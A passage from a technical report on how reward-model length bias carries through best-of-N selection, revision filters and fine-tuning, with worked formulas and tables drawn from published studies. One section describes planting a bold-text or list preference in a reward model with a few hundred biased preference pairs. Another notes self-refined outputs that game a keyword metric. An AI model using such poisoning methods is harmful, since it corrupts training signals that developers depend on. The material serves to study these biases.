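| 0.4 | +25 | +34 | +42 | +56 |
| 0.1 | +6 | +9 | +11 | +14 |
| −0.2 | −12 | −17 | −21 | −28 |

A shift of 42 tokens is easy to miss when reading individual examples. Under the same normal model, the lengths of the kept answers have a standard deviation of about 57 tokens, nearly as large as that of all candidates, and more than a fifth of the kept answers are shorter than the average candidate. The shift is clear in the mean over 1,000 prompts, which has a standard error of less than 2 tokens.

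### Earned and unearned length

A filter may keep longer answers because they are better or because they are longer. A simple model of the score separates the two:

score = quality + β · length + noise.

The coefficient β is the length bias per token. If the noise is unrelated to length, then

Cov(score, length) = Cov(quality, length) + β · Var(length).

Under the normal approximation, the length shift is m_N times the covariance of score and length, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Within that covariance, Cov(quality, length) contributes *earned* length, which enters the dataset because better answers tend to be longer, and β · Var(length) contributes *unearned* length.

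The same model gives the loss in quality from length bias. Suppose quality is unrelated to length and has a standard deviation of 1, while the length term and the noise each have a standard deviation of 0.5. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 1.22. Their correlation is 0.5 / 1.22 = 0.41 with length and 1 / 1.22 = 0.82 with quality. With N = 16, the kept responses are on average 0.72 standard deviations longer than the candidates and 1.44 standard deviations higher in quality. Without the length term, the quality gain would be 1.58 standard deviations and the average length would not change.

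In this example, the bias removes only about 9% of the quality gain, but it makes the kept answers 43 tokens longer on average if the standard deviation of length is 60 tokens. The biased filter still improves the data a great deal. Drawing 24 samples per prompt instead of 16 would make up the lost quality, but the kept answers would then be 0.80 standard deviations longer than the candidates.

The results change when better answers tend to be longer. The table adds cases where quality and length have a correlation of 0.3, again with N = 16 and noise of 0.5. Both outcomes are measured in standard deviations.

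| Correlation of quality with length | Length term in the score | Length shift | Quality gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 1.58 |
| 0 | +0.5 | +0.72 | 1.44 |
| 0.3 | none | +0.47 | 1.58 |
| 0.3 | +0.5 | +1.05 | 1.51 |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 1.49 |

In the third row, the dataset grows longer even though the reward model has no length bias. In the fourth, the bias more than doubles the increase in length but reduces quality by less than it did when quality and length were unrelated, because favoring long answers now also selects some good ones. A very small length bonus would slightly improve quality, since length is then evidence of quality that the noisy score only partly captures. But the best length term in this example is about 0.08, far below 0.5, and it raises the quality gain by less than 0.01.

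The last row matters for the newer reward models, whose scores hardly correlate with length within prompts. A length penalty can exactly cancel the part of the correlation that exists because longer answers are better. The kept answers are then as long as the candidates on average, so checking average length does not reveal that the filter has rejected some better answers because they were long.

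In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to the comparison in the first two rows. They edited the final layer of a reward model built on Mistral-7B to weaken its dependence on attributes such as length and confidence. The original and edited versions each picked the best of N responses from small Qwen and Llama models. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the edited version's picks to have less unnecessary wording and about the same quality. This is roughly what we would expect from the calculation if much of the extra length did not improve quality, but the edits could change several attributes at once, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of length.

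### Estimates from published figures

Papers often report how long responses are on average but seldom how much answers to one prompt vary. The longest of N answers can stand in for the missing figure. If lengths are normal, the longest answer is on average σ_L · m_N tokens above the mean, so

length shift ≈ ρ × (mean length of the longest of N − mean length).

Singhal and colleagues report both lengths for N = 8 in the three settings where they measured within-prompt correlations. The last column is this report's estimate, based on their numbers.

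| Setting | Mean length | Longest of eight | Within-prompt correlation | Estimated best-of-eight shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 tokens | 141 tokens | 0.72 | +30 tokens |
| Stack | 203 tokens | 249 tokens | 0.55 | +25 tokens |
| RLCD | 59 tokens | 117 tokens | 0.67 | +39 tokens |

These shifts are 30% of the mean for WebGPT, 12% for Stack and 66% for RLCD. WebGPT has the highest correlation, but its shift is smaller than RLCD's because its answers to a given question vary less in length.

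The kept responses cannot be longer on average than the longest candidates for each prompt. With eight WebGPT answers to choose from, that limit was 141 tokens, however biased the scorer. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because it changes what the model writes as training proceeds. When Singhal and colleagues used PPO with the same kind of reward model, the average WebGPT answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens.

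They also tested a filter that simply kept the longest of eight answers. Language models simulating human annotators compared that answer with an ordinary one and preferred it 48% of the time on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 52% on RLCD. Selecting for length alone therefore helped modestly on Stack and little or not at all elsewhere, even though such judges may themselves favor longer answers. This suggests that most of the estimated 30 added tokens on WebGPT would not make the answers better.

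The estimates are much smaller for newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* reports within-prompt correlations ranging from −0.061 to 0.168 on AlpacaEval, which imply shifts of −0.14 to +0.39 standard deviations of length at N = 64. For the four newer models on grade-school maths, the correlations imply shifts of at most 0.07 standard deviations in either direction, or about 4 tokens if the standard deviation is 60 tokens.

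### Where the approximation fails

Real answer lengths are usually skewed, with many short ones and a few very long ones. In an exponential distribution, which has this shape, the longest of 16 answers is on average 2.38 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.77 in a normal distribution. A reward model that ranked answers purely by length would therefore produce a larger shift than the formula predicts.

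When lengths are skewed, the correlation between score and length is also a poor predictor of how much selection changes length. Suppose one reward model scores each answer by its length and another by the logarithm of its length. Both rank all answers identically, so they keep the same ones. But if lengths are exponentially distributed, the correlation is 1 for the first model and only 0.78 for the second, and the formula would predict a shift of just 1.38 standard deviations for the second.

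The RLCD estimate is the least reliable of the three because a normal distribution with a mean of 59 tokens and a longest-of-eight average of 117 would give about 7% of the replies a negative length.

Token caps, by contrast, limit how much filtering can lengthen the data. If a model must stop at 256 tokens and its answers average 200, no filter can raise the average by more than 56 tokens, so the shifts of 74 and 98 tokens in the earlier table would be impossible. A cap may also reverse the preference for longer answers near the limit, since an answer cut off mid-sentence may score badly. Singhal and colleagues note that their Stack outputs were close to the length limit during training, which may help explain why the longest of eight outputs was only 23% longer than average.

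If the bias levels off, as Zhao and colleagues found it did beyond about 100 tokens, sampling more answers would soon stop adding length, whereas the formula predicts that the shift keeps growing. The bias may also be uneven in newer models. When *One Bias After Another* applied a length correction to AllenAI's reward model, the adjustments were minor up to about 2,000 characters but reached 20% of the score for long responses. This is thin evidence, but it is consistent with a penalty mainly on very long answers.

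The correlation also describes all the candidates, while a large N selects almost entirely from the top few percent. If length separates poor answers from average ones but is unrelated to how the good answers rank, the overall correlation will be positive, but the shift at N = 64 will be smaller than the formula predicts.

The average length shift across prompts should also be calculated by averaging the product ρ · σ_L over prompts, because multiplying the average ρ by the average σ_L can give a very different result. Suppose answer lengths have a standard deviation of 5 tokens and a correlation with score of 0.5 on half the prompts, and a standard deviation of 200 tokens and a correlation of 0 on the other half. The average correlation is 0.25 and the average standard deviation is 102.5 tokens, so multiplying the averages predicts a shift of 45 tokens at N = 16. The actual average shift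 is about 2 tokens, because length correlates with score only on the prompts whose answers barely differ in length.

#### Selection across prompts

The approximation assumes that the filter keeps one response for every prompt. If it keeps the highest scores overall instead, the exact formula still applies, and its covariance splits into two parts:

Cov(w, L) = average of the covariances within prompts + covariance between each prompt's average weight and its average length.

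Under best-of-N, every prompt has an average weight of 1, so the between-prompt part is zero. In the earlier example about Peru, eggs and pensions, keeping the three top-scored responses across all prompts raises the average length from 140 to 240 words. The entire increase comes from the change in prompts, since the filter did not select among the pension answers.

#### Measuring the shift directly

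A developer who has already scored a pool of responses can estimate the length of best-of-n picks without the normal approximation. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) describes an unbiased estimator of the average reward of best-of-n picks from a fixed pool, and the same method works for length. The developer sorts the M responses to a prompt from lowest score to highest. If n of them are drawn at random, the response at position j has the highest score in the draw with probability C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(M, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The expected length of the pick is the sum of the response lengths, each weighted by this probability.

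If the four answers from the start of this calculation are 150, 100, 300 and 250 tokens long, in order of rising score, their winning probabilities for n = 2 are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, so the expected length is 242 tokens and the shift is +42. For n = 4 the top answer always wins and the shift is +50. One pool of 64 answers per prompt gives the whole curve from n = 1 to n = 64 without further sampling, and it accounts for skew, caps and curved biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends that whenever researchers correct a reward model, they report the change in length under best-of-N or further training, together with changes in confidence and sycophancy, because correcting for length can push selection towards other traits.

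### Selection by other scorers

Keeping the preferred response from each pair in a comparison dataset is best-of-two selection, with a person or a language model as the scorer. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports average response lengths for several such datasets. In about 50,000 human comparisons from the LMSYS chatbot arena, preferred responses averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. Keeping only the preferred responses would raise the average by 16 words, or 9%. In about 170,000 AlpacaEval comparisons judged by GPT-4, the averages were 325 and 239 words, so the same selection would raise the average by 43 words, or 15%. Different models wrote the two responses in each pair, so part of each increase may occur because stronger models write longer answers.

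#### Planting a bias with a few hundred pairs

Zhang and colleagues also planted a bias in a reward model to measure how much biased data this required. They used bold text and lists rather than length. This choice helps the experiment because one can remove bold type from a response without changing its words.

The researchers started with response pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset with quality scores, and deleted every pair that contained the format being tested. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred response had the format and the other was the same response without it. They trained reward models from Llama 3 8B on this mixture and tested each model on 200 pairs that differed only in format.

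| Share of biased pairs added | Bold version scores higher | List version scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| none | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The original dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.70% is about 500 pairs at most, and around 100 were enough to create a clear preference for lists. This is probably because the added pairs all favor the same feature, as with length in WebGPT.

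Zhang and colleagues report that best-of-n sampling readily exploits the planted biases, as does training on the best and worst of several samples. The selection formula describes how this happens. If L is 1 when a response contains a list and 0 otherwise, the shift is the change in the share of responses with lists. If half the candidates contain a list and the correlation between having a list and the score is 0.3, then with N = 16 the normal approximation gives a shift of 0.3 × 0.5 × 1.77, or about 0.26. Roughly 76% of the kept responses would then contain a list.

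However, the win rates in the table don't give that correlation, because they measure how often the formatted version scores higher, not by how much. If a reward model added a tiny bonus to every list, the formatted version could win 100% of these tests, yet the bonus would barely affect a best-of-N filter if other differences between candidates were much larger.

#### Filtering by correctness

Filters that favor correct responses can shorten the data. In tests of reasoning models, *OpenThoughts* (2025) found that incorrect responses were significantly longer than correct ones for most models. Its explanation is that a long response may come from a model that is uncertain or overcomplicating the problem.

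If a filter keeps every correct answer and nothing else, the exact formula reduces to the share of incorrect answers times the difference in mean length between correct and incorrect answers. Suppose 75% of the answers are correct and average 8,000 tokens, while the incorrect ones average 12,000. The filter then lowers the average length by 0.25 × 4,000 = 1,000 tokens, from 9,000 to 8,000.

Part of such a shift would come from the change in prompts, because hard problems tend to produce both long answers and wrong ones. But *OpenThoughts* also compared several answers to the same competition problem, and choosing the shortest typically gave better results than choosing the longest or a random one. Shorter answers to the same problem thus tended to be correct more often, so a filter that kept one correct answer per problem would probably still favor shorter reasoning.

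#### Filtering preference pairs by influence

Developers also filter the comparisons that train the reward model itself. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) examined how this filtering affects length. They used TracIn, influence functions and TRAK to estimate how much each of 155,577 human comparisons would help a reward model predict preferences on science, maths and coding questions. They then kept the comparisons with the highest estimates and counted how often the preferred response was the shorter one.

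| Selection method | Shorter response preferred, top 10% kept | Shorter response preferred, top 90% kept |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 80.6% | 41.7% |
| Influence functions | 57.2% | 41.3% |
| TRAK | 45.3% | 40.1% |

The shorter response won 40.3% of comparisons in the full set and 39.9% in a random tenth. Strict selection by TracIn doubled that share, although none of the methods measures length directly. The paper's main text describes a skew towards longer responses, but its own counts show a skew towards shorter ones, in both words and characters.

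In the TracIn selection, the shorter response is preferred in four out of five pairs, so a reward model trained on it could easily learn to penalise length. Driss and colleagues suggest that such a shortcut may explain why the reward models trained on the strictest selections did so badly. Their average loss on held-out comparisons was 1.74 with TracIn and 1.76 with influence functions. A model that gave both responses in every pair equal scores would have a loss of 0.69, so these models must often have scored the rejected response well above the preferred one.

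Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. The influence-function selection was much less skewed than TracIn's but produced a slightly higher loss, and TRAK's was close to the original balance but still produced a loss of 1.02. The researchers also repeated the kept tenth of the comparisons ten times to keep the amount of training constant, so the models may have overfitted to it. They ran each selection only once and present the length counts as a description of the selected data, not as evidence that length caused the losses.

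## How revision and accept-or-reject filtering add length

Revision can lengthen a dataset whether or not longer answers score higher, whereas best-of-N sampling lengthens it only if longer candidates tend to score higher. A critique usually identifies something the draft lacks, such as a caveat, an example or a missing step, and the model then adds it. If revisions are on average 80 tokens longer than their drafts, a filter that accepted half of them at random and otherwise kept the drafts would still add 40 tokens to the average answer. A filter biased toward longer answers can add more.

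### What revision prompts ask for

In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5-Turbo revise 1,000 training examples chosen for their long responses. They first asked the model to explain why each answer was "not good" in terms of helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of detail and structure. They then asked for a better answer with the same content, and suggested that the model "adjust the level of details, add bullet points, or use comprehensive words". Adjusting the detail could mean cutting it, but the other suggestions are more likely to add text. The prompt also treats every answer as flawed, so the model has no option to leave a good one unchanged. *Reflection-Tuning* (2023), an earlier method for rewriting training data, also has "Level of Details" among its criteria.

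In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have the model compare its draft with a list of principles and answer KEEP or REVISE. Only drafts marked REVISE get a critique and a new version. The revision prompt warns against over-correcting but doesn't mention length. In one example, the draft is a 24-word refusal to help with separatist activities. The model judges the refusal appropriate but too limited, because it offers no lawful alternative. The revision keeps the refusal and addresses the criticism by suggesting community forums, educational campaigns and democratic participation, which lengthens the response to 51 words.

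A prompt can also limit the growth directly. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), the model must add qualities that experts found missing, but keep each response within 20% of its original length. This works because the limit is based on the original response. If each round's limit were based on the previous draft instead, ten rounds could make an answer six times as long.

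### Lengths before and after revision

Bell and colleagues report lengths for several models that critiqued and revised their own drafts under the same prompts. The first two columns come from a test with principles the researchers held out from training. The last two are averages that aren't specific to that test. The final answers include drafts that the model kept.

| Model | Draft | Final answer | Drafts revised | Revisions only |
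|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B | 84 tokens | 145 tokens | 62.8% | 205 tokens |
| Olmo-3-7B | 178 tokens | 229 tokens | 46.5% | 318 tokens |
| Mistral-7B | 318 tokens | 330 tokens | 98.7% | 327 tokens |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 714 tokens | 710 tokens | 21.0% | 655 tokens |

Tulu's answers grew by 73% and Olmo's by 29%. Mistral revised nearly everything but added only 12 tokens on average, and Qwen's answers hardly changed in length. The models with the shortest drafts added the most, perhaps because a critic can find more missing from a short answer.

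Human editors often add little. In *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), annotators wrote feedback on model responses and other annotators edited the responses to address it. Over 14,461 edits, the average length rose from 1,643 to 1,813 characters, or 10%. Most of this increase came from coding responses, where edits added 782 characters on average, probably through comments, explanations and the handling of special cases. Edits added 34 characters to general responses but removed 28 from science responses and 91 from multilingual ones.

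In the same study, a model's critiques of its own responses accounted for nearly all of the length added when it revised them. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 2,200 characters per response on MT Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn questions. When this model criticised and edited its own responses, the average rose to 3,587 characters. When a model trained on the human feedback wrote the criticism and the original model still did the editing, the average was only 2,321. The self-written feedback was four to five times as long as the trained model's and often encouraged more detail. The extra text didn't help on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions, where the self-edited responses scored 84.6, compared with 85.0 for the unedited ones and 87.0 for a system that used trained models for both criticism and editing.

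Removing the feedback didn't keep responses short either. Wang and colleagues trained one editor to use feedback and another to edit without it. Responses averaged 2,284 characters with feedback and 2,534 without. Specific criticism may therefore keep an editor from elaborating throughout a response.

A model's second answer can also be longer than its first when nobody has asked it to improve the text. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) reports the median lengths of models' answers to multiple-choice questions before and after a rebuttal. The second answer was longer in 29 of 34 comparisons. For GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, the median rose from 205 to 425 characters in one scenario and from 193 to 323 in the other. Replying to the rebuttal itself takes some words, so this is only indirect evidence about revision.

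Responses grew the most in a dataset of very short answers. In *Selective Reflection-Tuning*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) had a stronger model rewrite the Alpaca dataset, whose original responses averaged 65.5 tokens. The full set of rewrites averaged 377.2 tokens. Rewriting WizardLM, which had longer responses, raised the average from 348.5 to 518.7. Much of the growth in Alpaca may be useful, since a 65-token answer often leaves out explanation that a reader would want.

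Revision can also shorten an answer. When a model removes harmful instructions, as in *Constitutional AI*, a long draft may become a short refusal. In *Refining the Responses of LLMs by Themselves* (2023), GPT-3.5's repeatedly refined answers beat all competitors' on conciseness. But a shorter answer isn't always better. In a variant of the method that gave no guidance on what to improve, the first revision of a maths solution removed cumbersome steps but kept the wrong equation.

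### The acceptance rule

A filter that compares a revision with its original keeps the revision if

quality change + β · added length + noise > 0,

where β is again the length bias per token. If the noise follows the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of acceptance is σ(quality change + β · added length). A revision of unchanged quality passes 50% of the time if its length has no effect, 62% if its extra length is worth 0.5 score units, and 73% if it is worth 1.0. A revision that lowers quality by 0.5 but gains 1.0 from length still passes 62% of the time. The same bias blocks good cuts. If a revision improves quality by 0.5 but loses 1.0 because it is shorter, it passes only 38% of the time.

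A language-model judge may return a different verdict when it is run again on the same pair. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score, so its noise consists of errors that vary from text to text. When the filter is a reward model, the percentages are the share of many similar revisions that would pass.

Suppose originals average 200 tokens and revisions average 280, and the dataset keeps the original whenever the filter rejects its revision. An unbiased filter that accepts half of the revisions, regardless of length, produces a dataset averaging 200 + 0.5 × 80 = 240 tokens. If a length-biased filter accepts 70% of the revisions, and those average 90 tokens longer than their originals, the dataset averages 200 + 0.7 × 90 = 263 tokens.

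An unbiased filter would have let in 40 of the 63 tokens of growth. Another 16 come from accepting an extra 20% of revisions at the average added length of 80. The last 7 come from favoring longer revisions, since the accepted revisions make up 70% of the dataset and add 10 tokens more than the average revision. Revision itself therefore adds more length here than the bias does, and the bias acts mainly by letting more revisions through. A bonus of about one score unit per 90 tokens would produce roughly these figures if quality did not change on average and the added lengths had a standard deviation of 57 tokens.

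A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that a filter is biased toward length. In Cayir and colleagues' experiments, the judge preferred the first revision to the original 94% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this corresponds to an advantage of 2.75 score units, which would be a very large bonus for length alone. The judge also had a penalty for lengthy responses. But a filter that accepts 94% of revisions does little to stop their added length, even if it is unbiased.

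Other models barely prefer their own revisions. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) re-examined tasks where earlier work had reported gains from self-refinement and found that models preferred the refined version only about 54% of the time, an advantage of 0.16 units. Some refined sentences kept getting longer without using any new keywords, and often didn't address the feedback. Some code revisions only made variable names longer and more descriptive. Scores on the keyword task still rose with each round, so they didn't reveal the problem.

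When the same model critiques a response, revises it and decides whether to accept the revision, a bias toward detail can affect all three steps. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning from written feedback, warns that using the same model as generator and judge may amplify systematic biases.

Telling the judge to ignore length may not keep revisions short. Bell and colleagues later trained their models to revise, first on examples of which two thirds contained a revision, and then by rewarding revisions that a judge preferred to the draft. They instructed the judge not to reward length and slightly penalized outputs above 512 tokens. After training, Tulu's final answers on the held-out principles averaged 255 tokens, up from 145 when the untrained model was only prompted to revise.

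The researchers argue that some of this length is necessary. Across their models, the share of refusals that offered an alternative based on the principles rose from 72.5% to 91.1%. When both versions had revised and the trained model's answer was no longer than the other version's, a separate judge preferred the trained model's answer 76% of the time for Tulu and 73% for Mistral, so length can't explain most of those wins. For Olmo-3-7B the figure was 45%, with an uncertainty of about 12 percentage points either way because there were only 62 comparisons.

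### Which filtering rule adds most length

A developer can compare one revision with the original, choose the best of several revisions, or accept any revision whose score is above a fixed threshold. Choosing the best of several revisions adds the most length when each method is applied once and keeps one answer for every prompt.

Suppose the model writes four revisions of a draft, and the dataset keeps whichever of the five answers scores highest. If the scorer is unbiased and the answers are equally good on average, the original is kept for only 20% of prompts. The average answer then grows by 0.8 × 80 = 64 tokens, compared with 40 when there was one revision. With the length bonus from the earlier example, the original is kept for about 9% of prompts, and the scorer also favours the longer revisions, so the average length rises to about 296 tokens.

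Wang and colleagues used this kind of selection when they sampled up to 16 edits for each set of feedback and kept the one with the highest reward. Sampling 16 edits instead of 2 raised the Arena Hard score from 88.4 to 89.6. They chose only among the edits, so they never kept the original response.

With a fixed threshold, acceptance depends only on the revision's own score, so a revision can pass even if it is worse than a very good original. Like keeping the highest scores overall, a fixed threshold may also favour prompts that call for long answers. The added length depends on where the developer sets the threshold and what happens when a revision fails. If 70% of revisions pass and add 90 tokens, keeping the originals for the other prompts again gives an average of 263 tokens. Dropping those prompts leaves only revisions and gives an average of 290.

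Li and colleagues compared each revision of an Alpaca response with the previous version and discarded the example if the revision failed that comparison. They kept 37,114 of 52,002 examples, and the accepted responses averaged 345.9 tokens. If they had restored the original responses for the discarded examples, the average would have been about 266.

Repeating the comparison, as in the ten-round loop of Cayir and colleagues, can add more length than any of these rules. If each round accepted 70% of revisions, each accepted revision added 90 tokens, and the loop stopped at the first rejection, the average answer would gain 204 tokens. Real loops probably add fewer tokens in later rounds, as the critic's feedback leads to fewer additions. The table compares the rules, using the same assumptions for every round.

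| Filtering rule | Unbiased filter | Biased filter |
|---|---|---|
| One revision against the original | 240 tokens | 263 tokens |
| Best of four revisions and the original | 264 tokens | 296 tokens |
| Fixed threshold, original kept after a failure | 240 tokens | 263 tokens |
| Fixed threshold, prompt dropped after a failure | 280 tokens | 290 tokens |
| Repeated revision, up to ten rounds | 280 tokens | 404 tokens |

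Some pipelines combine these rules. *Evolving LLMs' Self-Refinement Capability via Synergistic Training-Inference Optimization* (2025) generates a chain of revisions, then filters it with either a rule or reward model scores. In each round, the model may edit the previous answer or disregard it and write a new one. Writing a new answer could interrupt the growth in length, since the model no longer has to build on a long draft.

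### Comparing accepted and rejected revisions

A developer can check whether a filter favors longer revisions by comparing the average added length of accepted and rejected revisions. In the worked example, both averages are 80 tokens with the unbiased filter, while the biased filter gives 90 for accepted revisions and about 57 for rejected ones. The average length of the finished dataset would not reveal the bias, because an unbiased filter that accepted 79% of revisions would also produce an average of 263 tokens.

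None of the studies above reports these two figures for a reward-model filter. One can estimate them for Li and colleagues' filter from the published averages. If the accepted Alpaca revisions are a sample of the full set of rewrites, the rejected ones must have averaged about 455 tokens, over 100 more than the accepted ones. For WizardLM, the same calculation gives about 517 tokens for rejected revisions and 520 for accepted ones. These estimates are rough because the method sometimes also rewrote the question. The filter was also unusual in that it kept whichever response made it easier for the model being trained to guess the question, which may count against long answers that wander from the question.

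Wang and colleagues compared good and bad edits of the same 3,274 responses, with people deciding which edits were good. Good edits followed the feedback and added 32.5 characters on average, while bad edits ignored it and removed 122.1. The researchers think some annotators shortened responses because deleting text is easier than writing it. The 155-character gap therefore probably reflects how carefully people edited rather than a length bias in how they judged the edits.

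A reward model trained on these pairs could still learn to favour length. Wang and colleagues trained one to prefer good edits to bad edits and to unedited copies, and the good edits were longer on average than both. They then used it to train their editor further, and the average edited response on MT Bench grew from 2,284 to 2,614 characters. They link the increase to the editor no longer copying about 30% of responses unchanged. But before this training, editing had added only 85 characters on average, copies included. If the copied responses had grown as much as the others, the average would have reached only about 2,320. The rest of the increase could come from better edits, a learned preference for length, or both.

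A length gap between accepted and rejected revisions is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that the filter favors length, because longer revisions may have fixed more errors. A filter can also favor length without producing a gap. If every revision added exactly 80 tokens, a length bonus would raise the acceptance rate for all of them and leave no difference between the groups. The developer can test for length bias by padding some originals with 80 tokens of repetition and submitting them as revisions. A filter that judged only quality should accept fewer than half of them, because the padding makes the answers slightly worse.

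## How the length shift passes into the fine-tuned model

If selection or revision makes the training answers 40 tokens longer, the trained model's answers may grow by 40 tokens, by 10 or not at all. The *transmission* is the change in the model's average answer length divided by the gap between the training answers' average length and the model's average before training. If the model averaged 200 tokens before training, the training answers average 240 and the trained model averages 230, the transmission is 30/40, or 75%.

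### Learning when to stop

Supervised fine-tuning has no separate target for length. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) gives the supervised fine-tuning loss as the sum of −log p over the tokens of a training answer, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token given everything before it. The last token marks the end of the answer, and the loss treats it like any other token. Training makes this end marker more likely where training answers end and less likely where they continue.

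Small changes in the probability of stopping have large effects on length. If a model writes 20-token sentences and stops after each one with a probability of 10%, it writes ten sentences on average, or 200 tokens. Lowering that probability to about 8.3% raises the average to 242 tokens.

The model also learns what to put in an answer. If the selected answers tend to give six tips and the other candidates give five, the model learns to start a sixth tip. It may also open with "Here are six tips", which makes it very unlikely to stop before the sixth. Similarly, if the selected answers often follow a recommendation with an example or an exception, the model becomes more likely to add one.

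In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao and colleagues changed only when the models could stop. They blocked the end marker until two fine-tuned Llama-2-7B models had written 150 tokens. This made the answers about as long as those of a third model trained on long responses, although those two models had learned nothing new about what to include.

### Why transmission can be partial

Fine-tuning usually makes only a few passes over the data in small steps, so the model's answer lengths may end up between their original values and those in the training data. The model also learns lengths that depend on the prompt. Training on long travel plans may barely lengthen its answer to a question about the capital of Peru, so transmission can look low if the test prompts call for shorter answers than the training prompts did.

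The loss function also affects how much of the length shift the model learns. In standard fine-tuning, the gradient that raises the observed token's logit is one minus the probability the model already gives that token. If a training answer ends where the model gave the end marker a probability of 2%, the gradient is 0.98. Some variants multiply the loss by the model's own probability for the token, which reduces the gradient to about 0.02. A model trained this way largely keeps its original behaviour where it gave the training tokens a low probability.

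Token limits can hide or add to the growth in length. A limit on output length during testing hides some of the growth. A limit on the length of training answers cuts off the longest ones before their end markers, so the model trains on long text without learning where to stop.

### RAFT

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) reported output lengths alongside rewards in *RAFT*, an early study of rejection sampling. They first fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the preferred replies in Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset. They then repeated rejection-sampled fine-tuning, which they call RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), with K replies to each of 2,048 prompts per round, until the reward levelled off. The table gives results on 4,608 held-out prompts, with a sampling temperature of 0.85 for the RAFT runs. Higher temperatures make the replies more varied.

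| Source of replies | Mean reward | Mean length |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset, rejected replies | 0.16 | 144.3 |
| Dataset, preferred replies | 1.87 | 154.2 |
| LLaMA-7B, original | −0.44 | 119.9 |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on preferred replies | 0.77 | 145.4 |
| RAFT, K = 8 | 2.18 | 157.7 |
| RAFT, K = 16 | 2.25 | 150.7 |
| RAFT, K = 32 | 2.33 | 150.0 |
| PPO | 2.08 | 127.8 |

The ordinary fine-tuning at the start gives an estimate of how much of the length shift passes into the model. The average length rose from 119.9 to 145.4, while the preferred replies averaged 154.2, so training closed about 74% of the gap. That share might have been higher if the model had not been limited to 128 new tokens, since the dataset's replies had no such limit.

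The rounds of selection then raised the reward by between 1.4 and 1.6 but the length by only 3% to 8%. Of the three runs, K = 8 had the longest replies and the lowest reward. Most of the improvement in reward therefore came from something other than length.

#### The unit of length

Dong and colleagues give no unit for these lengths. They can't be response tokens, because most of the averages exceed the 128-token limit. They can't be characters either. For the fine-tuned model that RAFT started from, the paper reports at least 8,198 different words and a ratio of different words to all words of 0.031. These figures imply at least 57 words per text, too many to fit in 145 characters.

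The figures probably count words or tokens in the prompt and reply together. Every row uses the same prompts, so the differences between rows still measure changes in the replies, and the 74% estimate is unaffected. But the percentage growth is understated, because the starting length includes the prompts. If the unit is tokens, the prompts must average at least 33 tokens, because one RAFT model averaged 161. The starting model's replies then averaged at most 112 tokens, and the growth with K = 8 was at least 11%.

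#### Why the replies grew so little

The most obvious reason is the 128-token limit, which applied to both the candidates and the final model. The limit may also have made some long candidates less likely to be selected. In two of the paper's seven examples, the starting model's reply breaks off mid-sentence, apparently at the limit, while the RAFT model's reply is shorter and complete. In one of these, about building a greenhouse, the starting model is still listing things to think about when it runs out of tokens. In other examples, the starting model answers with a short question and the RAFT model gives a few sentences of advice. Selection may therefore have lengthened short replies and shortened the longest ones.

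The reward model may also have had only a weak preference for length, since the preferred replies in the dataset were only about 10 units longer than the rejected ones. This explanation is less certain because a slight imbalance in the WebGPT comparisons was enough to produce a strong within-prompt correlation, and Dong and colleagues don't report that correlation for their reward model.

The selection formula predicts that replies grow more with larger K, but at temperature 0.85 they grew less. One possible reason is that a larger K selects more strongly against cut-off replies. Another is that the runs trained for different numbers of rounds. At temperature 1.0, training took 15 to 18 rounds to level off with K = 8, compared with 10 to 12 for the larger values. The order may also be due to chance, since it reverses at temperature 1.0, where average lengths were 146.1 for K = 8 and 156.2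 for K = 32. Four runs with K = 8 and different penalties for drifting from the starting model had average lengths from 140.8 to 149.3, and a stronger penalty didn't consistently give shorter replies. Differences of 5 or 10 units between single runs are therefore weak evidence about K.

The PPO model's replies became shorter even though its reward rose, so replies did not have to be longer to score higher with this reward model. PPO's drift penalty adds up over tokens, which can discourage long replies. The penalty probably doesn't fully explain the shortening, since halving it reduced the average length slightly further, to 125.0. In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, by contrast, PPO more than doubled the length of WebGPT answers.

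#### Passing length to another model

Dong and colleagues also trained GPT-Neo-2.7B, a smaller and weaker model. Its average reply length rose from 135.1 to 153.5 when it was trained on its own selected replies, and reached 161.5 when it was trained instead on LLaMA-7B replies that the filter had selected over a whole RAFT run. Training on one model's selected replies can therefore make another model's replies longer.

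The comparison doesn't isolate this effect very well. GPT-Neo had no earlier fine-tuning on dialogue, so some of the growth in its reply length in both runs may come from learning to hold a conversation. Its replies were also longer than LLaMA-7B's, which averaged 150.0 after RAFT with the same settings. GPT-Neo may have learned to continue like its teacher without learning to stop as reliably.

### Later evidence on training length

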